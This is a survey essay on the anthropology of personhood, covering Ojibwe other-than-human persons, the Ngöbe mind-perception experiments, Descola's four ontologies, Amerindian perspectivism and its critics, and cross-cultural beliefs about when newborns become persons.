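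These beings had social standing as well as minds. The Ojibwe called both human elders and powerful other-than-human persons "grandfather", and both could give a blessing and impose a taboo in return. Each animal species had a "master", who withheld game from hunters who were cruel to animals or handled their remains improperly. Matthews notes in *Ojibwe Personhood* that Ojibwe people often speak of some ceremonial objects as ritual brothers and treat them as such.

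Mary Black, who did fieldwork among the Ojibwe in the 1960s and 1970s, found that they often left the identity of a being open until later events settled it, which she called a "wait-and-see" attitude. Żerkowski recounts that one person who found a dead pelican knew it had been a thunderbird only when a storm followed. Black also found that people spoke only for themselves and expected others' experience to differ from their own.

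So the Ojibwe counted particular beings as persons on the basis of evidence, and could change their minds. But their existing beliefs influenced what they took as evidence. Adam Bigmouth, the son of a famous medicine man, once heard branches and ice cracking during a spring hunt and was sure that a *windigo*, a cannibal monster, was after him. He had grown up hearing stories about these monsters, and Hallowell acknowledged that another Ojibwe in the same place might not have perceived one.

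Black looked for an Ojibwe category that matched Hallowell's "persons" and did not find one. The nearest word, *bemaadiziwaad*, means roughly "those who are living" and, depending on the context, can cover human beings alone or all living things. Black thought that Hallowell had introduced his larger class because he needed a category that included both thunderbirds and human beings. "Other-than-human person" is therefore an anthropologist's term, and its use does not prove that the Ojibwe have the concept of a person and apply it more widely than Europeans do. Her finding does not undermine Hallowell's stories, since people can treat a bear and a grandfather alike without having a word for what they share.

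### Whether relationships make persons

Nurit Bird-David took the idea further in a 1999 article on the Nayaka, a people of southern India. In her account, a being becomes a person when the Nayaka deal with it, and above all share with it, not because they first decide that it is one. It remains a person for as long as the sharing continues. She developed the point using the Nayaka word *devaru*, for the other-than-human beings with whom they have such relationships. In *If Not all Stones Are Alive…*, Harvey (2017) makes a similar argument. He reads Keeper's answer as a remark about relationships and holds that a being must act as a person, by the local rules of good behaviour, to become one.

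Żerkowski objects that Hallowell didn't think this. Hallowell wrote about selves and souls, and his Ojibwe persons have an inner part that persists whether or not anyone is interacting with them. Birchstick's encounter supports Żerkowski. Birchstick had no relationship with the bear except that he had just tried to shoot it. He spoke to it because he already believed that bears understand speech, so in his case the belief about minds came before the relationship.

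Other evidence fits Bird-David's theory better. Swancutt describes young Christians among the Bidayuh of Borneo who have deliberately forgotten, or never learned, how to deal with their parents' spirits. The Bidayuh hold that spirits forgive ignorance of the rules more readily than carelessness by someone who knows them. A person can therefore avoid obligations to the spirits by staying out of the relationship, but nobody thinks this stops the spirits from having minds. Bird-David's theory seems to explain which beings have standing better than it explains which beings are thought to have minds. People can start and stop sharing with a being, but they usually need some reason to think that it will notice.

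### Yukaghir hunters and their jokes

Vasili Shalugin, an elderly hunter among the Yukaghir of Siberia, told Rane Willerslev that animals, trees and rivers are "people like us" because they move, grow and breathe. Stones, skis and food are alive too, he said, but they cannot move. Some Yukaghir explain the difference by saying that a stone has only a shadow soul, while people, animals and trees also have a heart soul, which makes them move and grow, and a head soul, which makes them breathe.

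Keeper thought that only some stones were alive, while Shalugin thought that all of them were alive but none were people. A researcher who asked both men only whether stones are alive would misjudge which of them was readier to treat a stone as a person. In the Yukaghir theory, souls separate persons from things, so Tylor was not wrong to look for them.

It is unclear how firmly the hunters hold this theory. After killing a bear, Yukaghir hunters take precautions so that its spirit will not retaliate. Willerslev watched an old man croak like a raven as he cut out a dead bear's eyes, so that the bear would blame the bird. His companion called out to the bear not to be fooled, and told it the old man's name. The old man was shocked for a moment, then burst out laughing, and the two cheerfully finished the job. On another occasion, hunters bought a plastic doll, fed it fat and blood, and bowed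 to it as their "spirit-master". They told Willerslev that they were just having fun.

Willerslev suggested that such people may not take their own animism very seriously, but people can joke about things they believe in. Many devout Christians tell jokes about St Peter, and the joke about the bear would not have been funny if nobody had thought the bear might be listening. The hunters also said that they would have no luck without laughter, which is itself a belief about spirits. Their behaviour does show that an anthropologist can't treat every solemn phrase at a ritual as a sincere statement about what exists.

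### The overextension hypothesis

Some scholars argue that all humans share one psychology for understanding minds, which evolved for dealing with people and animals, and that animists apply it too widely. They think this, rather than souls or relationships, explains why animist ideas are so common.

Stewart Guthrie argued that people tend to see agents where there are none because this is the safer mistake. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses little, while the opposite mistake may be fatal. Pascal Boyer explained ideas such as talking stones differently. He argued that even small children expect people, living things and inert objects to behave in different ways, and don't expect stones to think. A talking stone is memorable because it violates these expectations. People can also draw many inferences about it from what they know about minds, for instance that it may be offended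 or may lie. Boyer concluded that such ideas are widespread mainly because they are counterintuitive. His theory therefore doesn't require children to be natural animists, and it is compatible with Margaret Mead's finding that children on Manus, an island north of New Guinea, were not.

Hallowell had rejected the starting point of such theories. He wrote that saying the Ojibwe personify the sun implies that they first perceived it as a lifeless object, and he saw no evidence that they ever had. Boyer could answer that people can have an expectation without being aware of it. Both men would predict the same stories about stones, so those stories cannot show which of them is right.

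### The Ngöbe experiments

In *Grounding principles for inferring agency*, ojalehto, Medin and García (2017) compared Ngöbe adults in Panama with psychology students at Northwestern University, near Chicago, using an adapted version of an existing survey of how people perceive minds. The Ngöbe are an indigenous people, and the adults in the study came from an island community of about 600 who live by farming, fishing and diving.

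In the first experiment, 11 people from each group looked at photographs of 16 entities. These were four humans (including an infant and a fetus), three animals, two plants, five non-living natural kinds (sun, clouds, rain, ocean and rocks), a robot and a computer. The participants ranked them on capacities such as thought, communication, morality, hunger and desire, and could leave out any they thought lacked a given capacity.

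The second experiment had 24 Ngöbe and 35 student participants. Eleven of the students did it in Spanish, as the Ngöbe did, as a check on whether language was causing the differences. Participants answered questions about memory, communication, morality, hunger, pain and fear for 14 entities, including a tote bag. The table gives the percentage of rankings in which people included each kind of entity.

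| Kind of entity | Ngöbe, exp. 1 | US, exp. 1 | Ngöbe, exp. 2 | US, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93 | 85 | 95 | 99 |
| Animals | 100 | 83 | 98 | 98 |
| Plants | 55 | 21 | 70 | 39 |
| Non-living natural kinds | 45 | 8 | 31 | 4 |
| Robots and computers | 38 | 29 | 15 | 24 |
| Tote bag | – | – | 7 | 0 |

The Ngöbe were much more likely than the students to include plants and things like the sun and the ocean, but they were not more inclusive in every category. In the first experiment, the two groups included machines about equally often, though the students ranked them higher. In the second, the students included machines somewhat more often.

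The Ngöbe and the students also gave different reasons. Many Ngöbe thought a bark was enough to show that a dog communicates, while students often wanted to know whether the dog intended to send a message. In the first experiment, the Ngöbe referred to relationships and interactions about twice as often per hundred words as the students did, and the students referred to consciousness about five times as often as the Ngöbe. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the students did not talk more about brains and other inner parts.

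The second experiment also varied the wording. About half the participants heard questions in the usual form, such as whether a thing can feel hunger, and the rest heard a relational version, such as whether it can feel hunger for food or nutrients. The researchers expected the relational wording to help people who think of agency as interaction. It raised the Ngöbe's inclusions from 46 to 60 per cent overall but made no reliable difference to the students'.

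This result is hard to interpret. The increase was reliable for the non-living natural kinds, but also for the machines and the tote bag, and not for plants. It is hard to see why thinking about relationships would make a bag seem hungrier. ojalehto and colleagues acknowledge that asking about hunger for nutrients may suggest that the thing does get hungry, and that the Ngöbe may have been more sensitive to this suggestion. They correctly reply that the main differences between the groups also appeared with the original wording, but this doesn't explain the effect of the new wording.

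The evidence about life is more persuasive. Of the Ngöbe, 96 per cent said that the ocean is alive, 88 per cent said so of the sun and 42 per cent of rocks, compared with 14, 20 and 0 per cent of the students. The plants, machines and non-living natural kinds that the Ngöbe ranked as more alive also ranked higher on memory, communication and morality. The students showed no such pattern. They often credited machines with these cognitive capacities, but almost never with pain, fear or hunger.

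The researchers then used a statistical model to sort people by their answers alone. It produced two groups. One contained 31 of the 35 students and eight of the 22 Ngöbe whose data were complete enough to use, and the other contained the remaining 14 Ngöbe. As in Auhelawa, people in the same community held different views. Among the 14, those who fitted their group's pattern best tended to be older and to have had less schooling.

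According to ojalehto and colleagues, these results count against overextension. If the Ngöbe were just extending a universal idea of mind, they should extend it to computers too, and their judgements of life, thought and feeling should fit together as the students' do. The researchers propose that the Ngöbe infer agency from how a thing interacts with its surroundings, while Americans infer it from whether the thing has inner mental states.

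The experiments show that the two groups differ in which things they credit with agency and in the reasons they give. They are weaker evidence against Boyer. In the second experiment, both groups almost always included humans and animals, as they would if they shared a core idea of mind but had learned different things about the ocean and computers. Boyer's theory also concerns fast, automatic expectations, and people had time to think before ranking the photographs. The researchers note that what people say may not match their underlying concepts. A comparison with American farmers or fishermen would help, because the students differed from the Ngöbe in age, schooling and experience of nature as well as in culture.

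The experiments also reveal little about standing. Nobody asked the Ngöbe who said that the ocean is alive whether they owed it anything. The closest questions were about whether an entity can behave morally, not how others ought to treat it. Someone could rank the infant and the fetus near the bottom on that ability and still think they have stronger claims than anyone else in the photographs.

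## Descola's four ontologies and Amerindian perspectivism

The statistical model in the Ngöbe study sorted people into two groups by which things they credited with agency. The French anthropologist Philippe Descola had already attempted a similar grouping for all of humanity. He argued that there are only four basic ways of deciding what other beings have in common with oneself, and that each leads to different beliefs about which beings can be persons. He calls each way an ontology, meaning a people's basic assumptions about what kinds of beings exist. The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro focused on what the native peoples of the Americas say about how animals see themselves and humans.

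### From Amazonian hunters to a grid

Descola did his fieldwork among the Achuar of the Upper Amazon. In his lecture *Beyond Nature and Culture* (Descola 2006), which has the same title as his main book, he recalls being puzzled that Amazonian hunters kill animals for food but also regard them as persons to be treated according to social rules.

The leading theory of the time was Claude Lévi-Strauss's account of totemism, in which people use the differences between species as a model for the differences between human groups. One clan differs from another, for example, as the crow differs from the cockatoo. This theory did not fit hunters who thought that animals differed from humans only in degree. In the 1990s Descola therefore defined animism as the reverse of totemism, with people using the categories of their own social life to organise their relations with animals. Critics pointed out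 that this definition still assumed a division between nature and society, which Amazonians do not make.

Descola accepted the criticism. Like most anthropologists since Durkheim, he had tried to derive people's ideas about beings from their institutions, and he concluded that this was a mistake. Nobody can trade with a peccary (a kind of wild pig) or seduce one without first thinking that peccaries can trade or be seduced. He therefore decided to begin with the properties that people ascribe to beings.

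Descola took two properties from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who held that someone who set aside everything society had taught them would still have a body and intentions. Descola calls the first physicality, which covers a being's substance, form and ways of acting, and the second interiority, which covers mind, soul, intention and self-awareness. He then imagines a person with no knowledge of the world comparing another being with themselves. The being's interiority and physicality may each seem similar to their own or different, which gives four combinations.

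| Ontology | Interiority | Physicality | Example | Who can be a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | Similar | Different | Achuar | Humans and many animals, plants and spirits |
| Naturalism | Different | Similar | Modern Europeans | Humans only |
| Totemism | Similar | Similar | Nungar of south-western Australia | Humans together with the other beings of their totemic class |
| Analogism | Different | Different | Ancient China | No sharp limit; humans and other beings are composites with places in one cosmic order |

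The Achuar see peccaries, tapirs and toucans as separate tribes. Other peoples with this ontology say that such animal tribes have chiefs, shamans and rituals, as humans do.

Modern Europeans have believed, especially since Darwin, that their bodies are continuous with those of animals. They set themselves apart by mind, language and conscience, and so can exclude apes from personhood despite their close biological relationship. The word "different" in this cell needs careful reading, though, because the American students in the Ngöbe study plainly did not think that animals lacked an inner life.

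The Nungar had two groups, whose names meant "the catcher" and "the watcher" and were also the words for the white cockatoo and the crow. Catchers were supposed to have round faces, curly hair and a passionate temperament, while watchers were hairy, stocky and secretive. The catchers' group also contained eagles, snakes, mosquitoes and whales. Descola infers that the humans and animals in a group shared a set of properties, which the bird happened to show most clearly, and that people did not copy these traits from the birds.

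Analogists start from a world of countless separate things and look for resemblances to connect them. The Tzotzil and Tzeltal of southern Mexico pair each "elder" mountain with a "younger" one, and do the same with caves, fountains and the statues of saints in church. Descola also classes the Hindu caste system as analogist. He describes analogist persons as made up of many components, some outside the body. This description fits Marriott's cook, whose nature passes into her rice.

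Any two yes-or-no questions produce four categories, so Descola's scheme needs separate evidence that people everywhere distinguish interiority from physicality, and that one combination of answers dominates in each society. For the first claim, he cites developmental psychology and the ethnographic record. He knows of no people who conceive of an ordinary living human as a mind without a body, or, before the materialism of the late twentieth century, as a body without a mind. This is good evidence that everyone recognises something inner and something outer, but weaker evidence that they all draw the line in the same place. The Javanese whom Geertz studied did not draw it between soul and body.

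### Peoples who fit more than one cell

The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins wrote the foreword to the English edition of Descola's book, but he did not think it described four separate ontologies. In *On the ontological scheme of Beyond Nature and Culture*, he argues that animists, totemists and analogists all populate the world with beings of a human kind and differ in how they organise them. In ordinary animism, everyone has much the same relations with non-human persons. Totemism is a "segmentary" animism, in which each clan has non-human persons of its own. In analogism, which he calls "hierarchical" animism, a few great gods contain everything else. In Hawaii, for example, people, images, activities and natural things were all "myriad bodies" of one god or another.

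Sahlins's best evidence is that totemists tell animist stories. The Aranda of central Australia say that mulga parrots are the aunts of red kangaroos. By day, the parrots warn the kangaroos when hunters are near. At night, in the netherworld, both take human form, and the aunt brings her nephew water in a bag made of kangaroo hide. The next morning, the hunters see the bag as a patch of ground where kangaroos have licked for water.

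The Manambu, who live near the Sepik River in Papua New Guinea, are harder still to place. Their clans have totems, which they regard as kin. But they also told the ethnographer Simon Harrison that a tree is really a man, and that living people can't see this because their eyes are not clear. If someone fells his breadfruit trees, the ancestors are angry that he has cut their bones. Clans compete for totems too. When one claimed the clothing of colonial officials, a rival claimed the Queen, because the government crest on school exercise books showed its own totem, the cassowary. (The bird was an emu.)

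Descola (2014), in *The grid and the tree*, replied that Sahlins had confused how people identify beings with how they group and relate to them. This is a fair objection to Sahlins's labels, since "segmentary" and "hierarchical" describe groupings, and two peoples could group beings differently while agreeing about what those beings are. But it does not apply to the Manambu remark about the tree, which is about what a tree is.

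In his own table, Descola shows totemists, like animists, attributing to other beings an interiority similar to their own. His main disagreement with Sahlins is about analogism. The Hawaiian world looks like Descola's collection of unlike beings if one starts from the variety of things in it, but like Sahlins's few enormous persons if one starts from the gods.

Descola holds that anyone may use any of the four ontologies as circumstances require, but that one dominates in a given time and place. Without a way to measure dominance, no mixed case could count as evidence against this claim. Researchers could try to measure it by asking many people in one community about many beings, as in the Ngöbe study. Members of the same community in that study did not all fall into one group.

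### Whether the grid is itself Western

The British anthropologist Tim Ingold (2016) raises a different objection in *A Naturalist Abroad in the Museum of Ontology*, that naturalism is both one of Descola's four ontologies and the source of the whole classification. He points out that separating an inner mind from outer matter is what naturalists do. Descola first credits all humans with an awareness of this separation, then sorts them into naturalists and others. Ingold compares him to the zoologist Georges Cuvier, who divided animals into four kinds and thought that no intermediate form could survive.

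Ingold also asks how anyone acquires an ontology. The infant Descola would have become an animist if he had been raised in Amazonia, or an analogist if he had been born in France in 1449. Ingold thinks that children grow into ways of perceiving through their dealings with others and never arrive at a finished scheme, so he would rather study ontogeny (development) than ontology. He holds that we all live in one world but develop along different paths within it.

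Descola admits in his book that his starting point is "rooted in the familiar soil of naturalism". In *Modes of being and forms of predication*, he calls ontologies "styles of worlding", and he denies that they are just opinions about a world that is the same for everyone. He criticizes Ingold's alternative in his reply, *Biolatry: A Surrender of Understanding* (2016).

A distinction that originated in the West can still apply elsewhere, just as zero has a local origin but is used worldwide. Ingold raises a more troubling problem in his article when he quotes Gérard Lenclud, who asked how an anthropologist with a mind "formatted" by naturalism could learn an animist's perspective and explain it to others. Descola evidently learned it well enough to write about it, so either ontologies shape people's thinking less than he suggests, or naturalists and animists already have a good deal in common.

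### Why jaguars drink beer

Viveiros de Castro's theory of perspectivism grew out of Brazilian research on ideas of the person and his own fieldwork with the Araweté, according to *Perspectivism*, a Cambridge survey. In *Cosmological Deixis and Amerindian Perspectivism*, Viveiros de Castro (1998) drew on reports from across the Americas that animals see things differently from us. In these reports, jaguars see blood as manioc beer, vultures see the maggots in carrion as grilled fish, and tapirs see a muddy waterhole as a great ceremonial house. Each kind of animal sees itself as human and its fur or feathers as ornaments. Jaguars see humans as prey, while game animals see them as predators or spirits.

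His explanation begins with the soul. In these accounts, animals that are persons have the same kind of soul as humans. Whatever body it is in, this soul perceives the world in terms of houses, chiefs, beer, hunting and marriage, so each kind of person sees its own feast drink as beer.

In Viveiros de Castro's account of Amerindian perspectivism, a being's body determines which things fill a given role in its life. By "body" he means capacities and habits, such as what the being eats, where it lives, how it communicates and whether it lives alone or in groups. He does not mean the body's chemistry, in which he says Amerindians recognise a basic uniformity. A jaguar's body is suited to drinking blood, so blood has the place in a jaguar's life that beer has in a human's.

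In Viveiros de Castro's account of perspectivism, the human and the jaguar agree about what beer is and what it is for, but they live in different worlds, and the beer in the jaguar's world is the blood in ours. They do not hold different opinions about the same liquid. An animal's body is sometimes called its "clothing", which he compares less to a carnival mask than to a diving suit, worn to move and breathe like a fish, not to hide.

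Later summaries often omit the limits he set on the theory. The theory usually covers the great predators and the main game animals, not every species. Some peoples deny that present-day animals are conscious. Others may attribute a human kind of soul only to the spirit "master" of a species, and it is often unclear whether each individual animal has such a soul.

### "Human" as a pronoun

Viveiros de Castro used the theory to solve an old puzzle. Many Amerindian peoples call themselves by a word that observers have translated as "human beings" or "real humans", and so seem to deny that their neighbours are human. Yet they also say that jaguars and peccaries are human.

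He answers that such words work like the pronoun "we" and do not name a species. An English speaker who says "we" may mean her family, her town or all of humanity, and another speaker's "we" refers to other people. In the same way, *masa*, a word for "people" in north-western Amazonia, can cover the speaker's close kin, the local group, all humans or every being with a point of view. If a peccary used the word, it would refer to peccaries. Linguists call words whose reference depends on the speaker deictic, hence the title of his article.

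If this is right, nobody can list the beings that are human in such a language without first saying from whose point of view. The rule for using the word stays the same, but the beings it refers to change with the speaker. The evidence for this claim is uneven, because ethnographers can observe human speakers using the word more broadly or narrowly, but they know what a peccary would mean by it only from what people say about peccaries.

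Viveiros de Castro calls the resulting picture multinaturalism. Modern Western multiculturalists believe in one nature, which science describes, and many cultures, each with its own view of it. The Amerindian picture has one culture, shared by all persons, and many natures, one for each kind of body. He illustrates the contrast with a story from Lévi-Strauss about the Antilles soon after Columbus. The Spanish sent commissions to find out whether the natives had souls, while the natives drowned captured Spaniards and watched to see whether the corpses would rot. On his reading, neither side doubted what it took to be universal. The Spanish knew that the natives had bodies, and the natives knew that the Spanish had souls but suspected that their bodies were those of spirits.

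An old anecdote from the Caribbean is weak evidence for a theory about Amazonia, and Viveiros de Castro himself calls the reversal "perhaps too symmetrical to be more than speculative". What people say about food is better evidence. The Piro of Peru, for instance, say that they differ from white people because they eat "real food", a view on which people have to keep making their bodies.

### A meeting in the forest

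Hunting is dangerous in such a world because the hunter may lose his own point of view. In a typical story that Viveiros de Castro describes, a man alone in the forest meets what looks like an animal or another person. It speaks to him, and he realises that it is a spirit or one of the dead. If he answers, he accepts that the other is the "I" in the conversation and he is the "you". He then begins to see as it sees and becomes a being of its kind, and from this new point of view the other was the human all along and he was the prey.

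Only a shaman can talk to such beings and come back as a human. Shamans therefore manage relations with them, and also deal with the dangers of eating meat. If a game animal has a soul like a human's, eating it is close to cannibalism, and its spirit may take revenge by making the eater ill. In some places, a shaman removes the danger by spiritually turning the meat into plant food before anyone eats it.

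The forest story is a composite of many tales. Swancutt summarises a more specific case from the anthropologist Casey High's study of the Waorani of Ecuador. A Waorani shaman adopts a jaguar-spirit, which treats him as its father and enters his body at night. People warn each other not to talk to him then, because the jaguar may attack anyone whose name comes up. A victim's relatives may kill the shaman in revenge, but this can make matters worse, because the orphaned jaguar-spirit goes on killing out of grief.

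The case fits perspectivism in that talking with the wrong being can be fatal and one body can have two points of view. But the Waorani seem to worry less about how the jaguar sees them than about whom it will kill. They also attribute to it the feelings of a bereaved child, which a listener can understand without a theory of multiple natures.

### Turner and the Kayapo fire

Terence Turner, an American anthropologist who worked with the Kayapo of Brazil, thought that Viveiros de Castro had misread Amazonian myths. Many of these myths describe a time when animals and humans lived alike and could talk to each other. Viveiros de Castro concludes that animals are former humans who kept a human soul under their new bodies.

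Turner (2017), in *The Fire of the Jaguar*, uses the Kayapo story of how people got fire to argue that the animals of mythic times were not human in the present sense. In the story, a jaguar couple had a single burning log and cooked the game that the husband shot with his bow. They could not make another fire, and they had no children. They adopted a human boy, who grew up, broke off a piece of the burning log and took it to his village. The men then fetched the whole log, and each woman lit her own fire from it. For Turner, human culture began when people used fire to make more fire. Before then even the humans lacked culture, so the animals' likeness to them did not make the animals human as people are now. He reads the myth as an explanation of how that likeness ended.

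Turner accepted that the Kayapo recognise non-human persons. The Kayapo think that animals have spirits, songs and families, and that a den is a kind of house. But they do not think that animals have a men's house, the building at the centre of a Kayapo village. Turner also saw no reason to suppose that a human and an anteater would both call a meal a sandwich. A human watching an anteater feed might say that it is eating its sandwich, but the anteater might equally think of the human as licking up his ants.

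Turner also objected that perspectivism gives each species one fixed point of view. In Kayapo ceremonies, dancers wear feathers and claws and sing as animals in the first person, and by the end they have become fully social humans. Viveiros de Castro can account for the costumes, since he says that putting on an animal's mask activates the powers of its body, but he has more trouble with the men's house. Other Amazonian peoples do give animals complete villages with chiefs and ceremonies, so the Kayapo case counts against a theory about "Amerindian thought" as such but does not refute one about a common tendency. Turner's critique first appeared in 2009, and a Brazilian journal published a Portuguese translation by Lucas de Jesus Santos, *A crise do estruturalismo tardio*, in 2026.

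### Ramos on generalisation and its risks

Alcida Rita Ramos, an anthropologist at the University of Brasília, made the charge of overgeneralisation more broadly in *The Politics of Perspectivism* (2012). She argues that there are "no Indians in general", and that Viveiros de Castro cut passages out of their context and pasted them together. For example, he often cites the Makuna of Colombia, among whom jaguars and humans exchange viewpoints. Ramos does not dispute this, but says he missed *yurupary*, the complex that holds the Makuna system together. It includes spirits, ritual objects, places and times, and for the Makuna it is the power that moves the world.

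Ramos also noticed that studies by Viveiros de Castro's followers describe Indians in much the same way, wherever they live and whatever their history. This could be because researchers find what the theory leads them to look for, or because the peoples of the region are alike in this respect. Ramos can't rule out the second explanation, since she chose not to examine the individual studies. Viveiros de Castro has conceded part of her point, saying that his strength, or weakness, has always been synthesis and comparison more than fine-grained analysis.

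Ramos's other worry is political. Perspectivists often write about predation and cannibalism, and readers outside universities may take the words literally. In the late 1980s the Brazilian military proposed breaking up Yanomami land into 19 "islands" on the ground that the Yanomami were too violent, and it used newspaper reports of an anthropologist's work to support the proposal. Perspectivists had nothing to do with this, and a description can be true even if people misuse it. But Ramos also thinks the evidence for this predation is often poor, and writers who take such a risk should at least have good evidence.

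She praises one of his ideas, "controlled equivocation", without reserve. He argues that a translator should assume the two sides mean different things by what seem to be the same words, and keep looking for the difference.

### Graeber and the hail charm

Viveiros de Castro and David Graeber, an anthropologist who worked in Madagascar, disagreed about how deep such differences go. Graeber wrote in 2005 that Ravololona, a Malagasy charm, cannot really prevent hail from falling on anyone's crops. In a 2015 lecture, Viveiros de Castro objected that this dismissed the concept of magical power held by the Merina, a people of the central highlands, and left Western assumptions unchallenged. Graeber understood him to mean that an anthropologist should treat such a concept as part of a reality that outsiders can never completely understand. This depth of difference is called radical alterity.

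Graeber replied in *Radical alterity is just another way of saying “reality”* that he had lived for over a year in a village that such a charm had once protected, and had never met anyone there who called himself Merina. His neighbours said that Ravololona never worked. Most said that some other charm probably did stop hail, but a few said that none did. He had expected to find a different ontology in Madagascar, but the people he met argued about magic for entertainment and agreed that most of its practitioners were frauds.

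He also asked where one reality ends and another begins. People all over Madagascar have similar ideas about medicine but different ideas about ancestors. If they share a reality for one purpose but not for another, he saw no reason they couldn't share one with Londoners when it comes to epidemics. He also thought that radical alterity silences the people it is supposed to honour. If a diviner's concepts hold only in the diviner's own world, he can't tell anyone else that they are wrong about theirs.

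A defender of Viveiros de Castro could say that someone who calls one charm a fraud may still believe in a kind of power that Europeans do not. That is true of most of Graeber's neighbours, though not of those who rejected hail charms altogether. In any case, perspectivism is hard to cite as an example of radical alterity, because Viveiros de Castro explained it in terms of pronouns and diving suits, and readers who had never been to Amazonia understood him.

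### What peoples must share for the grid to compare them

Descola can put the Achuar and the French in one table only by assuming that both compare other beings with themselves, and that "interiority" and "physicality" mean the same thing for both. In *An exchange between Philippe Descola and Bruno Karsenti*, the philosopher Bruno Karsenti finds a "decentered universalism" in Descola's work. The phrase fits because the scheme takes no people's ontology as the standard but still depends on something all peoples share.

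Interiority meets the requirement fairly well, because an Achuar hunter and a French zoologist could both understand the question of whether a peccary makes plans or knows what it is, even if they answered differently.

Descola's contrast between animism and naturalism is more doubtful when it comes to physicality. When he says that animists think bodies are different, he means their form and behaviour. He notes that animists do not distinguish beings by their substance, because all beings eat one another. When he says that naturalists think bodies are similar, he means that they consist of the same matter and obey the same laws, which answers a different question. An animist hunter and a naturalist zoologist might agree that a peccary is flesh and blood like themselves and that it has a different snout and different habits, but disagree only about whether it thinks it lives in a village.

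## How newborns become persons

Descola's grid compares whole kinds of beings, such as peccaries and crows, but doesn't explain when a particular human being becomes a person. In many societies, a newborn becomes a person only after a waiting period, during which people may keep it indoors, withhold a name or call it something other than a child. The wait ends with an act such as naming, a first outing, a first feeding or baptism, or with a sign that the baby is developing.

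| People | What ends the wait | When |
|---|---|---|
| Netsilik Inuit, Arctic Canada | Naming | Within four days |
| Mandinka, West Africa | Shaving the head | Eighth day |
| Murngin, northern Australia | First smile | Three to six weeks |
| Bororo, Brazil | Naming, once the body has "hardened" | Five to six months |
| Maasai, East Africa | Naming and leaving seclusion | Usually four to six months, sometimes three years |
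| Gusii, Kenya | Acquiring "sense" | Six or seven years |

The Murngin call a newborn by the same word as a fetus until the baby smiles. Maasai mothers and babies stay apart from the clan until the baby is named. Before then, the baby may have a temporary name, such as "my womb", according to Paukwa's *Maasai Naming Ceremony*.

Lancy (2013), in *Babies Aren't Persons*, assembled more than 200 cases from ethnography, history and archaeology, and concluded that most societies see infants, and even older children, as not yet persons. Several peoples, including the Dogon and the Fulani, appear more than once, so there are fewer societies than cases. Lancy also describes all of the cases as showing evident delay in granting personhood, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the world's societies delay it. Researchers indicated when the delay ended in only 43 cases. It ended within the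 first year in about 15 of these, and between the ages of five and nine in 16.

Lancy sorts the reasons for waiting into three models:

- **Not yet ripe.** The baby is too soft, weak or ignorant to be a person. Women of the Nurzay, a Pashtun people, compare a newborn's flesh to raw meat and say that swaddling makes it solid, like cooked meat.
- **Unconnected.** The baby still belongs to its mother's body and has to join its father's kin. The Lepcha of the Himalayas treat it as still in the womb for three days and call it a "rat-child".
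- **Two worlds.** The baby has come from the spirits and may go back to them. The Ashanti of Ghana waited to see whether a newborn was a human child or a wandering ghost.

### The Wari'

Among the Wari' of Brazil, a baby becomes a person gradually. In a 1996 article, the anthropologists Beth Conklin and Lynn Morgan reported that the Wari' think other people's body fluids build a child, first semen and blood in the womb and then breast milk. Sharing these fluids also makes people kin. The Wari' compare a baby to unripe fruit because it is "still being made".

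In *Where Have All the Babies Gone?*, Gottlieb (2000) quotes Conklin and Morgan's finding that the Wari' acquire personhood gradually and can lose some or all of it. In a sense, personhood begins when a baby first breastfeeds. The milk adds to the baby's body and creates a social tie to the woman who gave it. Marriott's Indian cook also passed something of herself to the people she fed, but they were already persons.

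Other Amazonian peoples have similar ideas. Both Huaorani parents fast to harden their baby's body, so the father can also help to make the child. *Co-Parenting with the Land in Amazonian Ecuador* (2025) describes food taboos and the shaping of babies' bodies among Kichwa speakers, along with shared breath, often in the form of speech. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti has likewise argued that people achieve personhood by degrees.

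### The Beng

The Beng of Ivory Coast think babies start out knowing more than adults do. They believe babies are reincarnated ancestors who have just come from *wrugbe*, the afterlife, where everyone speaks every language. In *Babies as Ancestors, Babies as Spirits*, Gottlieb (2004) recalls playing "This Little Piggy" with the toes of a six-month-old girl, Amwe, and laughing at herself because the baby could not understand the words. Amwe's mother, Amenan, took offence. She knew no English herself but insisted that Amwe understood perfectly well.

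When a Beng baby cries for no clear reason or refuses the breast, its parents consult a diviner. Spirits or ancestors speak with the baby and pass on its wishes to the diviner, who translates them for the parents. When a boy named Kouassi was a month old, he cried day and night. A diviner said that the baby wanted a cowry bracelet and a silver one, and that his real name was Anie. His mother found the bracelets, everyone began calling him Anie, and he reportedly stopped crying. Babies also have parents in wrugbe, the afterlife, who may snatch them back if their parents in this life neglect them.

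Among the Beng, a newborn is still wholly in wrugbe until the stump of the umbilical cord falls off and is, as Gottlieb puts it, "not yet a 'person'". If it dies before then, nobody announces the death or holds a funeral. Its grandmothers apply herbs to the stump day and night to dry it out. On the day the stump drops off, the women give the baby its first enema, and its maternal grandmother ties a grass necklace around its neck. The child then takes years to leave wrugbe completely. One diviner said that this happens by the age of seven, when children can describe their dreams or understand that a parent has died.

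The Beng therefore delay recognizing a newborn as a person even though they don't doubt that it has a mind. The same is true of many of Lancy's "two worlds" cases. The Yoruba of Nigeria believe that some children, called *abiku*, intend to die and rejoin their spirit companions, and may return several times to torment the same parents. Believing that a child has such intentions means believing that it has a mind. Lancy found that beliefs about two worlds were the most common reason for withholding personhood, so a delay in granting it is poor evidence that people think infants are mindless.

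Beliefs about when mental capacities appear vary widely. According to Gottlieb, people on Ifaluk hold that children have no mind for their first five or six years. Gusii mothers rarely spoke to their infants, even while nursing them, because conversing with a child who lacked "sense" would have seemed eccentric. But they still carried and fed their babies, so they evidently thought that a child who could not understand them had some claim to their care. Among the Beng, by contrast, Gottlieb rarely saw five minutes pass without somebody talking to a baby who was awake.

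### What admission changes

Being recognized as a person can change whether killing a baby is a crime. The Netsilik Inuit had to decide within four days whether to keep a newborn. After that, the baby had a name, and killing it was murder.

In other places, the seriousness of a killing increased with the victim's age. The Franks' sixth-century Salic law set the penalty for killing a free woman of childbearing age at 600 sous, compared with 60 for a baby boy and 30 for a baby girl. Because killing a baby carried a penalty, the baby had some standing, though much less than its mother.

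Burial and mourning can also differ for children who die before they are named or baptised. The Aymara of the Andes buried children who died without a name or godparents far from the house and the cemetery, because the children still belonged to the mountain spirits. European churches refused unbaptised babies burial in consecrated ground. The Tonga of southern Africa held no mourning for a baby who died before it had a name, because the death did not involve the ancestral spirits.

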